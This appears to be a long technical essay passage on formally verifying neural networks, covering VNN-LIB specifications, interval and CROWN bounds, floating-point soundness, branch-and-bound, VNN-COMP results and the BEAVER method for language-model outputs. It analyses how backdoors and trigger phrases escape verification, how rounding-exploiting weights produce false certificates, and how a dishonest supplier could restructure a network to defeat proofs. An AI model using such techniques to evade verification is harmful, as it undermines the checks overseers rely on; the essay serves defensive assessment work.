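Verifiers usually read their properties in VNN-LIB, a format that researchers originally designed with local robustness in mind, according to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025). Cordeiro and colleagues show that the one-line robustness formula can take a couple of thousand lines in version 1.0 for a single image dataset. A query in that version could refer to only one network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 1.0's lack of a formal syntax led verifiers to adopt incompatible versions of the language.

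Version 2.0, announced in December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025), fixes much of this. It gives every query an exact mathematical meaning and allows queries about several networks and about values in their hidden layers. An assessor can now state the author-name rule directly, using two copies of one network, or ask whether a model gives the same answers before and after retraining.

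Queries must also specify which kind of numbers they use. Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. Cordeiro and colleagues cite researchers who built backdoors that a verifier cannot detect if it ignores this rounding. VNN-LIB 2.0 still allows exact arithmetic, but only if the query's writer explicitly asks for it.

Cordeiro and colleagues want a single language for training a network, stating its properties and connecting them to the surrounding program. This would help with the embedding gap, because engineers could write rules about real objects and let a compiler translate them into rules about numbers.

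An assessor still doesn't know what to specify for malware. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that a specification should cover the inputs a network will receive in normal operation, but that in most cases nobody can define this set precisely. Specifications therefore usually approximate it with small regions around the training examples. Cordeiro and colleagues see no reason to require any particular behaviour elsewhere. That may be fair for a network that receives only ordinary inputs, but an attacker can deliberately send files outside those regions.

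## Static analysis of neural networks

Even with an exact specification, an assessor needs an analyser that can summarise the network's operations precisely enough to verify the property. One interval was enough for the ten-line parser. Summaries of a network get looser as the network gets deeper and the range of inputs gets wider, even though its operations are mostly multiplications, additions and ReLUs, which look just as easy to summarise.

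### Abstract interpretation

In *Static Analysis for Machine Learning*, Urban (2024) writes a small network as an ordinary program. Each neuron becomes an assignment such as x₁₀ = −0.31x₀₀ + 0.99x₀₁ − 0.63, followed by a line that replaces a negative result with zero. An abstract interpreter can run this program on descriptions of sets of numbers instead of individual numbers.

*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes the general scheme. An abstract value a describes a set of possible values, written γ(a). If a is the interval from 0 to 255, γ(a) contains every number in that range. Each operation in the network has an abstract transformer, which computes a description of the operation's outputs from a description of its inputs. The transformer is sound if the output description covers every output the operation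 could produce from those inputs, even if it also covers outputs that can never occur.

Let X be the set of inputs and ψ the set of outputs that the specification permits. The analyser starts with a description of X, applies the transformers in order and ends with a description a of the network's outputs. Because every step is sound,

f(X) ⊆ γ(a).

If γ(a) ⊆ ψ also holds, the analyser has proved the property for every input in X. If it doesn't hold, either the network violates the property or the description is too coarse, and the result doesn't show which.

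### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest version stores a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron. In a linear layer y = Wx + b, an output is smallest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower bound and every input with a negative weight is at its upper bound. Let W⁺ be the matrix W with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ the same matrix with its positive entries set to zero. Then

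l_y = W⁺l_x + W⁻u_x + b

u_y = W⁺u_x + W⁻l_x + b.

ReLU never decreases when its input grows, so if the input lies between l and u, the output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u).

These formulas give the exact range of a single neuron if its inputs can vary independently. Usually they can't. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* has a small example with two inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1:

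y₁ = x₁ + x₂

y₂ = x₁ − x₂

z = y₁ + y₂.

The formulas give [−2, 2] for both y₁ and y₂, which is correct. Adding these intervals gives [−4, 4] for z, but z equals 2x₁, so its true range is [−2, 2]. To reach 4, both y₁ and y₂ would have to be 2, which requires x₂ to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The intervals don't record that y₁ and y₂ share an input. If the specification requires z to stay below 3, the network satisfies it for every input, but interval analysis can't prove it.

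The analyser raised the same kind of false alarm on the parser when it did not keep track of the fact that n and m were equal. This happens occasionally in ordinary code, but the neurons in a network layer typically all depend on the same inputs, so nearly every addition makes the analysis less precise.

### Errors that compound with depth

The analysis carries each layer's excess width forward as if it were real, and the next layer stretches it further. With interval bounds, a linear layer multiplies the widths of its input intervals by |W|, the weight matrix with all minus signs removed. After k layers the widths can grow like ρᵏ, where ρ is the spectral radius of |W|, the long-run growth factor under repeated multiplication by |W|.

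Suppose a network applies the layer for y₁ and y₂ repeatedly, with no ReLUs in between. Every entry of |W| is 1, so each interval doubles in width at every layer. The true range doubles only every second layer, because applying the layer twice turns x₁ and x₂ into 2x₁ and 2x₂. After ten layers, the outputs lie between −32 and 32, but interval analysis gives −1,024 to 1,024. After twenty layers, the interval range is 1,024 times too wide.

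### Linear relaxation: CROWN and alpha-CROWN

An analyser can avoid much of this loss by storing formulas instead of intervals. Urban gives the example of a small network that takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and picks whichever of two classes has the higher score. Interval analysis puts the first score in [0, 10] and the second in [−4, 4]. These ranges overlap, so it can't prove which class wins. The formulas for the scores in terms of the inputs are 3x₁ + 3x₂ + 2 and x₁ + x₂ − 1. Their ranges are [2, 8] and [−1, 1], so the first class always wins.

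The formulas are exact here because every hidden ReLU receives a positive number and passes it on unchanged. When a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative, no single linear formula describes its output. CROWN, a method from 2018, handles this by enclosing the ReLU between two straight lines:

1. Find bounds l and u for the input x of each ReLU. If l ≥ 0, the output is x. If u ≤ 0, the output is 0. Both cases are exact.

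2. If l < 0 < u, use the inequalities λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l). The upper line runs from zero at x = l to u at x = u. The lower line is valid for any slope λ from 0 to 1.

3. Start from the network's output, written as a linear formula in the last hidden layer. To get a lower bound, replace each ReLU with its lower line if its coefficient is positive and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative. Then substitute the weights of the layer before, and continue backwards until only the network's inputs remain.

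4. Find the smallest value of this formula over the permitted inputs. An upper bound works the same way with the lines swapped.

The result is two linear functions of the original input that bound the network's output from below and above. In the earlier example, the backward pass gives z = 2x₁ and proves that z stays below 3.

Urban extends the two-class network to show what the lines add. The new layer computes r = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The first score is now 1.5(x₁ + x₂) + 2 − 2r, and the second score is r. Since r lies between 0 and 1, an analyser that forgets where r came from gets [0, 5] for the first score, which overlaps with [0, 1]. The ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 1, so the upper line gives r ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂). Substituting this, the first score is at least 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 2, which is never below 2. The first class wins again. (Urban uses DeepPoly, a close relative of CROWN that draws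 the same upper line.)

Because λ can be chosen freely, Alpha-CROWN gives each uncertain ReLU its own slope, called alpha, and adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the lower bound as far as possible. The bound is sound at every stage, so the analyser can stop at any time.

The upper line is still loose. If a ReLU's input ranges from −w to w, the line is w/2 too high at zero. A wider input region makes each line looser and leaves more ReLUs uncertain. Treating each ReLU separately also loses precision. In another of Urban's examples, two ReLUs have inputs that satisfy |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 2. Their outputs can add up to at most 2, but bounding each ReLU with its own lines allows a sum of 3. Methods that enclose several ReLUs jointly can recover the true maximum, but they need more computation.

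### Memory and network size

The extra precision takes a lot of memory. Besides the weights, CROWN has to store the coefficients of its formulas, in matrices that can be as large as the weight matrices. Alpha-CROWN also stores slopes for every neuron, every property and every input region it handles at once. In one six-layer network for recognising digits, the weights took 1.5 megabytes, but the slopes took about 1.5 gigabytes when the verifier split the problem into thousands of parts, as branch-and-bound verifiers do.

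The multi-GPU study, published in June 2026, tried two ways of dividing this load between two graphics processors. One of them, tensor parallelism, splits both the weights and the coefficient matrices. On a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, it cut peak memory per processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes.

But neither processor then has everything needed to calculate CROWN bounds for the ReLUs inside a split section, so the researchers used interval bounds there. The error grew quickly with depth. For networks with two layers of 256 neurons, the final bounds were within 10⁻⁷ of those from a single processor. With four layers they were off by up to 5.6, and with six layers by up to 792. The bounds were still sound, but a lower bound that is 792 too low is unlikely to prove anything about which class scores highest.

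The other method, fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the stored weights and reassembles one layer at a time. Its bounds were identical to the last bit. It reduced peak memory by 34–39% on networks with layers of 4,096 or 8,192 neurons, but did not reduce it on the six-layer digit network because slopes took up almost all the memory.

The widest network in the study had about a billion weights, as some language models do, but it had only one hidden layer, and the study reports its memory use but no proved property. The largest network with a reported proof was an image classifier with 95 megabytes of weights, or roughly 24 million weights. The only transformer had about 75,000.

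In November 2026, Singh and colleagues made it feasible to analyse larger networks by removing repeated work. An analyser spends much of its time working out which coefficients can be nonzero and how to store them. The result depends on the network's architecture, not its weights or inputs, so their system, Scepter, works it out once and generates a program that does only the remaining arithmetic. On graphics processors, Scepter ran DeepPoly 5.7 times as fast as auto_LiRPA, the library behind the multi-GPU study. It also completed the analysis for VGG-16, an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons. None of the other DeepPoly implementations they tested could analyse a network with more than about 968,000 neurons.

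The regions in these largest tests were tiny, though. For VGG-16, each input number could change by at most 0.000075. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image can store is 1/255, or about 0.0039. That is about 52 times as large, so the region around a photograph contains no other 8-bit photograph. The result is impressive engineering, but it gives an assessor almost no assurance that the network can withstand altered images.

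Faster analysis is more useful when engineers can state a meaningful property. Singh and colleagues tested 80 stability properties of a neural network that controls a quadrotor drone. The analyser split the input range into small pieces, where its bounds are tighter, and checked each piece. It proved all 80 properties with Scepter, each in under 19 seconds, but only 12 with auto_LiRPA within a limit of 25 seconds.

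### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Singh and colleagues prove that Scepter computes the same bounds as the analyser it replaces, but only in exact arithmetic. Most proofs about networks have a similar condition, but deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation. Because of this rounding, the order of addition can change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders.

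Rounding can break even obvious mathematical properties of a function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, which takes less computation than the sigmoid functions it replaces, the S-shaped curves that some networks use in their layers. SoftSign is defined as x/(|x| + 1) and never decreases as x grows. But in 32-bit arithmetic, its output falls from 0.9375 to 0.93749994 when the input rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

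Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish between soundness for the mathematical network and soundness for the deployed one. They tested eight well-known verifiers on networks built to behave differently depending on numerical details of the computer running them, and none was sound for the deployed network. Szász and colleagues expect that a verifier will need to know the exact precision and order of operations the deployed network uses, which is difficult if the order varies from run to run.

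In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found, with a different kind of proof, that how much this matters depends on who supplied the weights. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes. If the winning score leads every other score by more than Lε, where L is the constant for that pair of scores, no input within distance ε can change the winner. Murray examined a certifier that applies this rule and whose code has a formal proof of correctness.

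For three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found no false certificates for test images at the usual distances. They appeared only at distances of about two millionths or less. Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors became much larger but accuracy barely changed. The certifier then issued false certificates for at least 24 of the 9,549 digit images it certified, and for at least 7.9% of the certified images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. So an assessor can probably ignore rounding at 32-bit precision for a model like these from a trusted developer, but not for one from an unknown developer.

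Murray's remedy is to require a larger lead,

lead > Lε + E,

where E is a proved limit on the effect of rounding for every input within distance ε. This makes the test harder to pass. The following table gives the percentage of test images that a network both classified correctly and had certified, first assuming real numbers and then allowing for 32-bit rounding. GPUPoly is an implementation of DeepPoly, and Murray's comparison is generous to it because it undercounts some of the rounding. The two methods use differently shaped regions, so the fair comparison is between the two columns for the same method.

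| Test images | Murray, real numbers | Murray, 32-bit | GPUPoly, real numbers | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |

GPUPoly loses more because it adds a rounding allowance to each product, and these allowances build up through the layers much as interval errors do. Neither method lost any certificates with 64-bit arithmetic, but neither could certify anything with 16-bit arithmetic. This is a serious limitation because, as Manino and colleagues note, AI hardware often favours 16-bit or even 8-bit formats. Murray's certifier also handles only fully connected ReLU networks and does not cover processors that combine or reorder operations in non-standard ways.

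### Types, names and data flow

It's tempting to conclude that static analysis carries over to neural networks after all. Abstract interpretation came from program analysis, and it proves facts about infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them. Zhang and Wiklicky (2026), in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*, put the point generally: a program can simulate any network, so any framework that analyses programs can in principle analyse networks. (Their own version estimates how likely different outputs are and gives up the guarantee for every input, so it could miss a rare input that an attacker chooses.)

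This is mathematically right, and the resulting proofs are useful for small input regions and networks of moderate size. But the tools that engineers already use on code do much worse. Manino and colleagues wrote 912 test problems as C programs, ranging from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 weights, and ran eight leading software verifiers on them. On average, the verifiers answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no verdict on the rest. CBMC solved the most problems, 371, but also reported 121 faults that didn't exist. ESBMC solved 162 and made no mistakes. The verifiers couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

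Some of this is an engineering problem, and Manino and colleagues found that most of the tools improved considerably after an earlier version of their benchmark came out. A deeper difference is that source code contains much more than arithmetic. In the ten-line parser, the type of a byte and the declaration of the array gave the analyser the two limits it compared, and the data flow from the file to the loop shows that the sender controls the length. The names in the code also help a programmer understand the warning.

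A hidden neuron in a neural network has no declared range or purpose, and its type is just "floating-point number". Tracing the flow of data rarely helps, because in a fully connected layer every input can affect every neuron. The checker for leaks between users in a batch avoided this problem because the boundaries between users were part of the architecture.

The missing information matters most for backdoors, because an assessor who doesn't know the trigger has to analyse a wide range of inputs. Suppose malicious files have a suspicion score s between 0.8 and 1, and t, which records the attacker's author name, can be anything from 0 to 1. The poisoned toy network computes ReLU(s − t). A clean network might compute ReLU(s + t) − ReLU(t), which simplifies to s for these inputs, so its score never falls below 0.8. Interval analysis gives a lower bound of 0 for the poisoned network and −0.2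 for the clean one, so it can't prove that either score stays above the gateway's threshold of 0.5, and it makes the clean network look slightly worse.

CROWN can distinguish these two networks because both ReLUs in the clean one always receive inputs that are zero or more, so t cancels out. In a large network, an input region wide enough to include an unknown trigger will leave many ReLUs with inputs that could be either positive or negative. The bounds will then usually be too loose to prove anything even about a clean model, so a failed proof is weak evidence of a backdoor.

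## Symbolic execution and exhaustive proof

Static analysis loses precision whenever a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative. Symbolic execution avoids this by following the two cases separately, as it does with an if-statement in ordinary code, and doing exact arithmetic in each. Whether this works for a neural network depends on how many cases there are and whether a solver can handle the formula for each.

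### ReLUs as branches

A programmer could write each ReLU as an if-statement. Once a symbolic executor fixes which branch each ReLU takes, the whole network becomes one linear formula, and a set of linear inequalities describes the inputs that follow that path. Solvers are very good at linear problems like these.

Bollig's small network for finding the larger of two numbers computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). Symbolic execution finds four paths:

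| Condition | Output |
|---|---|
| x₁ > x₂ and x₂ > 0 | (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ − 0 = x₁ |
| x₁ > x₂ and x₂ ≤ 0 | (x₁ − x₂) + 0 − (−x₂) = x₁ |
| x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₂ > 0 | 0 + x₂ − 0 = x₂ |
| x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 + 0 − (−x₂) = x₂ |

The output is the larger input on every path, so this is a proof for all pairs of numbers.

Three ReLUs have 2³ = 8 combinations of on and off, but half of them don't matter here because x₂ and −x₂ can't both be positive. In general, n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for 100 ReLUs. That is far too many to check, but a network with few inputs can reach only a tiny fraction of them.

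### Counting the regions

Suppose a layer of 100 ReLUs has two inputs. Each ReLU switches on along a straight line in the plane of possible inputs, and the lines divide the plane into regions. Within a region, no ReLU switches. The first line makes two regions out of one. Each new line crosses every earlier line at most once, so the second line adds at most 2 regions, the third at most 3, and so on. The total is at most

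1 + (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,051.

A solver could easily check 5,051 cases. For d inputs, a standard result in geometry gives the maximum as

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. With 100 ReLUs and 10 inputs, this is about 1.9 × 10¹³. With 100 inputs or more, it is the full 2¹⁰⁰.

Each added layer can multiply the number of regions. Inside one region, the inputs to the next layer's ReLUs are still linear functions of the original inputs, so that layer can divide the region again. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs. One such layer makes at most about 2.4 million regions, so six make at most about 1.8 × 10³⁸. That upper bound is far too many regions to list, but it is much smaller than 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), the number of on/off patterns for 300 ReLUs.

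A perception network, which processes images or sound, has many more inputs. Even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so a first layer with fewer ReLUs than that could reach every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. The verifier can keep this manageable by checking only a small region around one picture, where most ReLUs may be unable to switch. The difficulty of a proof should therefore depend heavily on how many inputs can vary, and by how much.

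### One path with an unsolvable formula

Many language models have few or no branches. They use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, and attention consists of multiplications, exponentials and a division. For a prompt of fixed length, such a model follows a single path when it computes the next token's probabilities.

The difficulty is now the formula. A query and a key both depend on the input, so comparing them multiplies unknown numbers together. Attention then puts the result in an exponent. With a single unknown x, the fraction that one token receives might be

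e^(x²) / (e^(x²) + e^x).

The next layer computes new queries and keys from such fractions, multiplies them and puts the result in another exponent. After dozens of layers, the formula is far too complex for current solvers. Verifiers therefore go back to bounding each smooth function between straight lines, and split its input range into smaller pieces when the bounds are too loose.

### NP-completeness

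In 2017, *Reluplex* proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete when the property consists of linear inequalities on inputs and outputs. The problem is therefore as hard as 3-SAT, which involves deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each made of three conditions joined by "or".

The proof translates such puzzles into networks, as does a set of test problems described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). One way to do this is to use 1 for true and 0 for false. In the clause "a, or not b, or c", the number of conditions that hold is then t = a + (1 − b) + c. ReLU(1 − t) is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds, so adding up one ReLU per clause gives the number of clauses that fail.

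The network also has to reject inputs like 0.5. For each variable, ReLU(a) − 2ReLU(a − 0.5) equals 0 when a is 0 or 1 and is positive in between. An input that makes all these terms 0 is therefore a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which no known method does.

This theorem is a weaker argument against verifying networks than it may seem, because constraint solvers for ordinary code also have to solve 3-SAT. The theorem describes the worst case, and many real problems are easier. In the 2025 competition, three tools solved all 100 translated puzzles, which had up to 100 variables.

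### Branch-and-bound

*Reluplex* also introduced a way to avoid most of the cases. It first looked for a solution to the linear constraints, tried to repair any ReLU that this solution violated, and split a ReLU into two cases only when the repairs kept failing. Most leading verifiers now use branch-and-bound, which works like symbolic execution with pruning:

1. Bound the network's output with linear relaxation. If the bounds prove the property, stop.
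2. Search for an input that violates the property. If the search finds one, stop.
3. Otherwise, choose a ReLU whose input can be either positive or negative, and split the problem into those two cases.
4. Treat each case in the same way, with the new condition added, and discard it as soon as the bounds prove the property there.

If the verifier splits every uncertain ReLU, only exact linear problems remain. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks, at least in exact arithmetic.

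Linear relaxation alone cannot prove that the output of Bollig's network is never below x₁ for inputs between −1 and 1. The upper line for the third ReLU is (1 − x₂)/2, which is 0.5 too high when x₂ = 0, so the best lower bound on the output minus x₁ is −0.5.

The verifier now splits on the sign of x₂. In both cases, ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) equals x₂, so the output minus x₁ equals ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ − x₁. This is at least 0 because ReLU(z) is never less than z. The verifier needs two cases instead of four paths because it doesn't have to determine which input is larger.

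A verifier can also split the range of an input, which works well if the network has few inputs. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs gives 32 boxes, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 inputs of a small picture gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

The number of uncertain ReLUs also depends on how the network is written. Kaulen and colleagues describe ReluSplitter, a tool that makes a network harder to verify without changing what it computes. For example, if a ReLU's input z always lies between 1 and 5, the ReLU just returns z and needs no split. The expression ReLU(z − 3) − ReLU(3 − z) + 3 also equals z, but each of its ReLUs can be on or off. The researchers built the tool to make better test problems, but a dishonest supplier could use the same trick to stop an assessor from completing a proof.

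### Results from VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Eight teams took part in 2025, although one withdrew during the evaluation. The problems came from 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines alpha-CROWN with branch-and-bound. It settled 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the regular track (95%), meaning that it either proved the property or found a counterexample. But 1,080 of those problems came from a single benchmark with networks of about 4,000 weights, so results for individual benchmarks are more informative. Here are α,β-CROWN's results on eight of them.

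| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 of 150 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
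| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some lattice networks have 67 million weights but only two inputs, and five of the seven tools settled every problem on them. VGG-16 has many inputs, but it is not a clear exception because some of its properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves very few inputs free.

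The vision transformers had the worst results in this table, even though they are small. They have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The properties to be proved let each pixel value change by only 1/255. However, the benchmark excludes images that simple methods could settle, and the two benchmarks above it in the table also exclude easy cases. The tool would probably settle a larger share of randomly chosen images.

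The malware result is encouraging for the mail gateway, but Kaulen and colleagues had not yet received a description of what the properties require. The proofs may cover only small regions around the test files.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers the following year's competition, which had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won again and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems. On CIFAR-100 it settled 160 of 200, up from 129. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second and settled 3,108 problems, so writing a good verifier may no longer be the main obstacle.

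The 2026 competition also gives a rough idea of how much splitting adds. A baseline tool called SuperSimple used CROWN and alpha-CROWN without branch-and-bound. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. For ACAS Xu the figures were 54 and 139. (The comparison is somewhat unfair to SuperSimple, which ran without a graphics processor.)

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this has limits. One new benchmark used six image classifiers trained this way. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, the verifier α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 problems. Widening one network raised its ordinary accuracy from 83.54% to 85.37%, but timeouts rose from 658 to 1,433 per 10,000 problems. The share of images it classified correctly with a proof of robustness fell from 66.04% to 60.28%.

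Assessors also need to consider bugs in the verifiers. The 2025 competition included 50 false properties whose counterexamples were hard to find. NeuralSAT reported 12 of these properties as proved, and a tool called CORA reported 18 as proved. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, although its team had designed the benchmark. The organisers want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program could check.

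### The number of possible prompts

The properties in these competitions cover a small box of inputs, or a network with few inputs. Someone assessing a language model would like a proof that covers every prompt a user could type. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years.

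A verifier that can only send prompts to the model and read the results may have to try every possible prompt, because any prompt it skips could make the model break the rule. A verifier with access to the weights could in principle reason about many prompts at once, but it would need a compact description of those prompts and bounds on the model's activations that stay tight through many layers of attention.

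The sentence classifiers in the table illustrate one way to describe a set of prompts. They are meant to recognise certain kinds of question, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model converts a sentence and several paraphrases of it into points with 30 coordinates each. The property to be proved is that a small network gives the correct class to every point in the smallest box containing them.

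α,β-CROWN proved 433 of these properties and found counterexamples to 647. The proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the points. A new paraphrase could land outside the box, and a counterexample inside the box might not correspond to any sentence.

### BEAVER: every likely response to one prompt

Fixing the prompt makes the problem much easier, because the network then computes with known numbers and the only branches come from the choice of each next token. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this to calculate guaranteed bounds on the probability that a response obeys a rule.

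Their program, BEAVER, needs an oracle that reads a complete response and always gives the same verdict on it. It stores possible responses in a tree, where each branch adds a token. The probability of reaching a point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities along the way:

μ(t₁…tₙ) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁…tₙ₋₁).

At each step BEAVER picks the most probable unresolved sequence. If the sequence is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. If it is complete, the oracle judges it. The bounds are then

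lower bound = total probability of responses that obey the rule

upper bound = 1 − total probability of responses that break it.

Suppose a gateway's language model must not reveal staff email addresses. For one prompt, the first token is "Sorry" with probability 0.6, an employee's address with probability 0.3 (treating the address as one token), and something else with probability 0.1. BEAVER expands "Sorry" and finds that the response ends there with probability 0.9. The complete response "Sorry" obeys the rule and has probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the lower bound on the probability of obeying the rule rises from 0 to 0.54.

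BEAVER then expands the address, where the model ends the response with probability 0.8. The resulting response breaks the rule and has an overall probability of 0.24, so the upper bound falls to 0.76. After three runs of the model, the chance of a response that obeys the rule is between 0.54 and 0.76. The gap of 0.22 is the probability of the responses that BEAVER hasn't resolved.

This method is branch-and-bound over responses. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that, among verifiers that start from an empty tree and expand one sequence per run, none can resolve every sequence above a chosen probability in fewer runs than this method.

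The experiments covered five models with between 4 and 70 billion weights. The three tasks checked for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text, with 300 prompts each. A prompt counted as risky if the model would break the rule more than 10% of the time. For Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, 279 prompts on the toxicity task were risky, one was safe and 20 remained undecided. With the same maximum number of runs, a verifier that added up the probabilities of randomly sampled responses could classify only 34 prompts.

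Across all five models, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as the sampling verifier on toxicity, but only 1.2 times as many on insecure code. On the code task, it left 120 to 161 of the 300 prompts undecided, depending on the model. A single prompt took about two minutes. BEAVER finished all 300 in under 25 minutes by working on 32 at once, using one graphics processor, or two for the largest model.

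The researchers limited responses to 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks. Longer responses have many more branches, each with a lower probability. The results also apply only when the software samples from the model's probabilities unchanged. The bounds are only as meaningful as the oracle. For toxicity, the oracle was another neural network, so BEAVER proved bounds on how often that network would flag a response as toxic, not how often a person would.

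### A proof about one prompt and a proof about all prompts

For one prompt p₀, BEAVER can prove a statement like

P(the response to p₀ obeys the rule) ≥ 0.9.

To exclude a backdoor, an assessor would need

for every prompt p, P(the response to p obeys the rule) ≥ 0.9.

A poisoned model may behave well until a prompt contains the attacker's phrase. BEAVER can correctly certify such a model on a prompt without the phrase, but the certificate doesn't cover the same prompt with the phrase added. BEAVER uses the model's output probabilities and doesn't examine the weights for signs of such a phrase.

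Running BEAVER on every prompt isn't realistic. At 300 prompts in 25 minutes, running it on just the 2.5 billion possible two-token prompts would take about 400 years.

Wadhwa and colleagues instead draw prompts at random from a large collection that combines ordinary requests with adversarial instructions. From 300 prompts, they conclude with 95% confidence that, for each of the five models, at least 42% of the collection for the email task is risky. This is strong evidence that the models are unsafe in these conditions, but random samples are less useful for showing that a model is safe. If all 300 prompts had been safe, up to about 1% of the collection could still have been unsafe at the same confidence level. An attacker could look for those prompts or use one from outside the collection.

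### Weighted automata

Agarwal and colleagues, whose paper appeared in October 2026, propose a way to reason about all texts at once. They want to translate a transformer into a weighted automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each token has a matrix M that describes how it moves weight between the states. The automaton computes a number for a text, such as its probability, by multiplying the matrices for its tokens:

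f(w₁…wₙ) = ν M_{w₁} M_{w₂} … M_{wₙ} τ,

where ν describes the starting state and τ the final weights. Analysts have well-developed methods for such machines. For example, they can combine an automaton with a second one that recognises forbidden text, and then calculate the total probability of all forbidden texts without listing them.

The translation has two steps. First, the researchers rewrite attention so that it reads one token at a time. Attention computes a weighted average, so it is enough to keep a running total of the weighted values and a running total of the weights. (Their formulas divide by the total weight twice, but removing the second division fixes this.)

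Second, they build a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the model's output for that beginning followed by that ending. If scaling and adding a few rows can produce all the others, a small automaton can reproduce the whole table. Otherwise, a standard matrix method finds an approximation with a limited error.

The method covers only one layer of attention. The running totals depend on the last token's query, so the calculation needs this query from the start. In a single layer, each token in the vocabulary has only one possible query, so one could keep separate totals for each. In a second layer, the query depends on all the earlier text, so keeping separate totals for each token no longer works.

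The table is also very large. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, with beginnings and endings of at most two tokens, it has about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns, or roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. Agarwal and colleagues have not yet run their method on a real transformer, and they expect any similar approach to face the same trade-off between accuracy and computation.

They also propose a test that compares samples of a model's output with a known automaton and accepts the model if the two distributions are close overall. This test needs only samples, so it would work on a model whose weights are secret. But it could easily accept a model with a backdoor, because rare behaviour barely changes the overall distribution.

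## Fuzzing and test coverage

A fuzzer only has to run the program, so it doesn't need tight bounds or solvable formulas. This makes fuzzing attractive for networks too large to verify. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes testing as an alternative that requires less computation and works on networks of practical size, but gives up mathematical proof.

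The fuzzer changed a file, ran the ten-line parser on it, and kept the file if it was useful. Reaching a new branch showed progress, and a crash showed failure. Neural networks provide very little of either signal.

### The same code for every input

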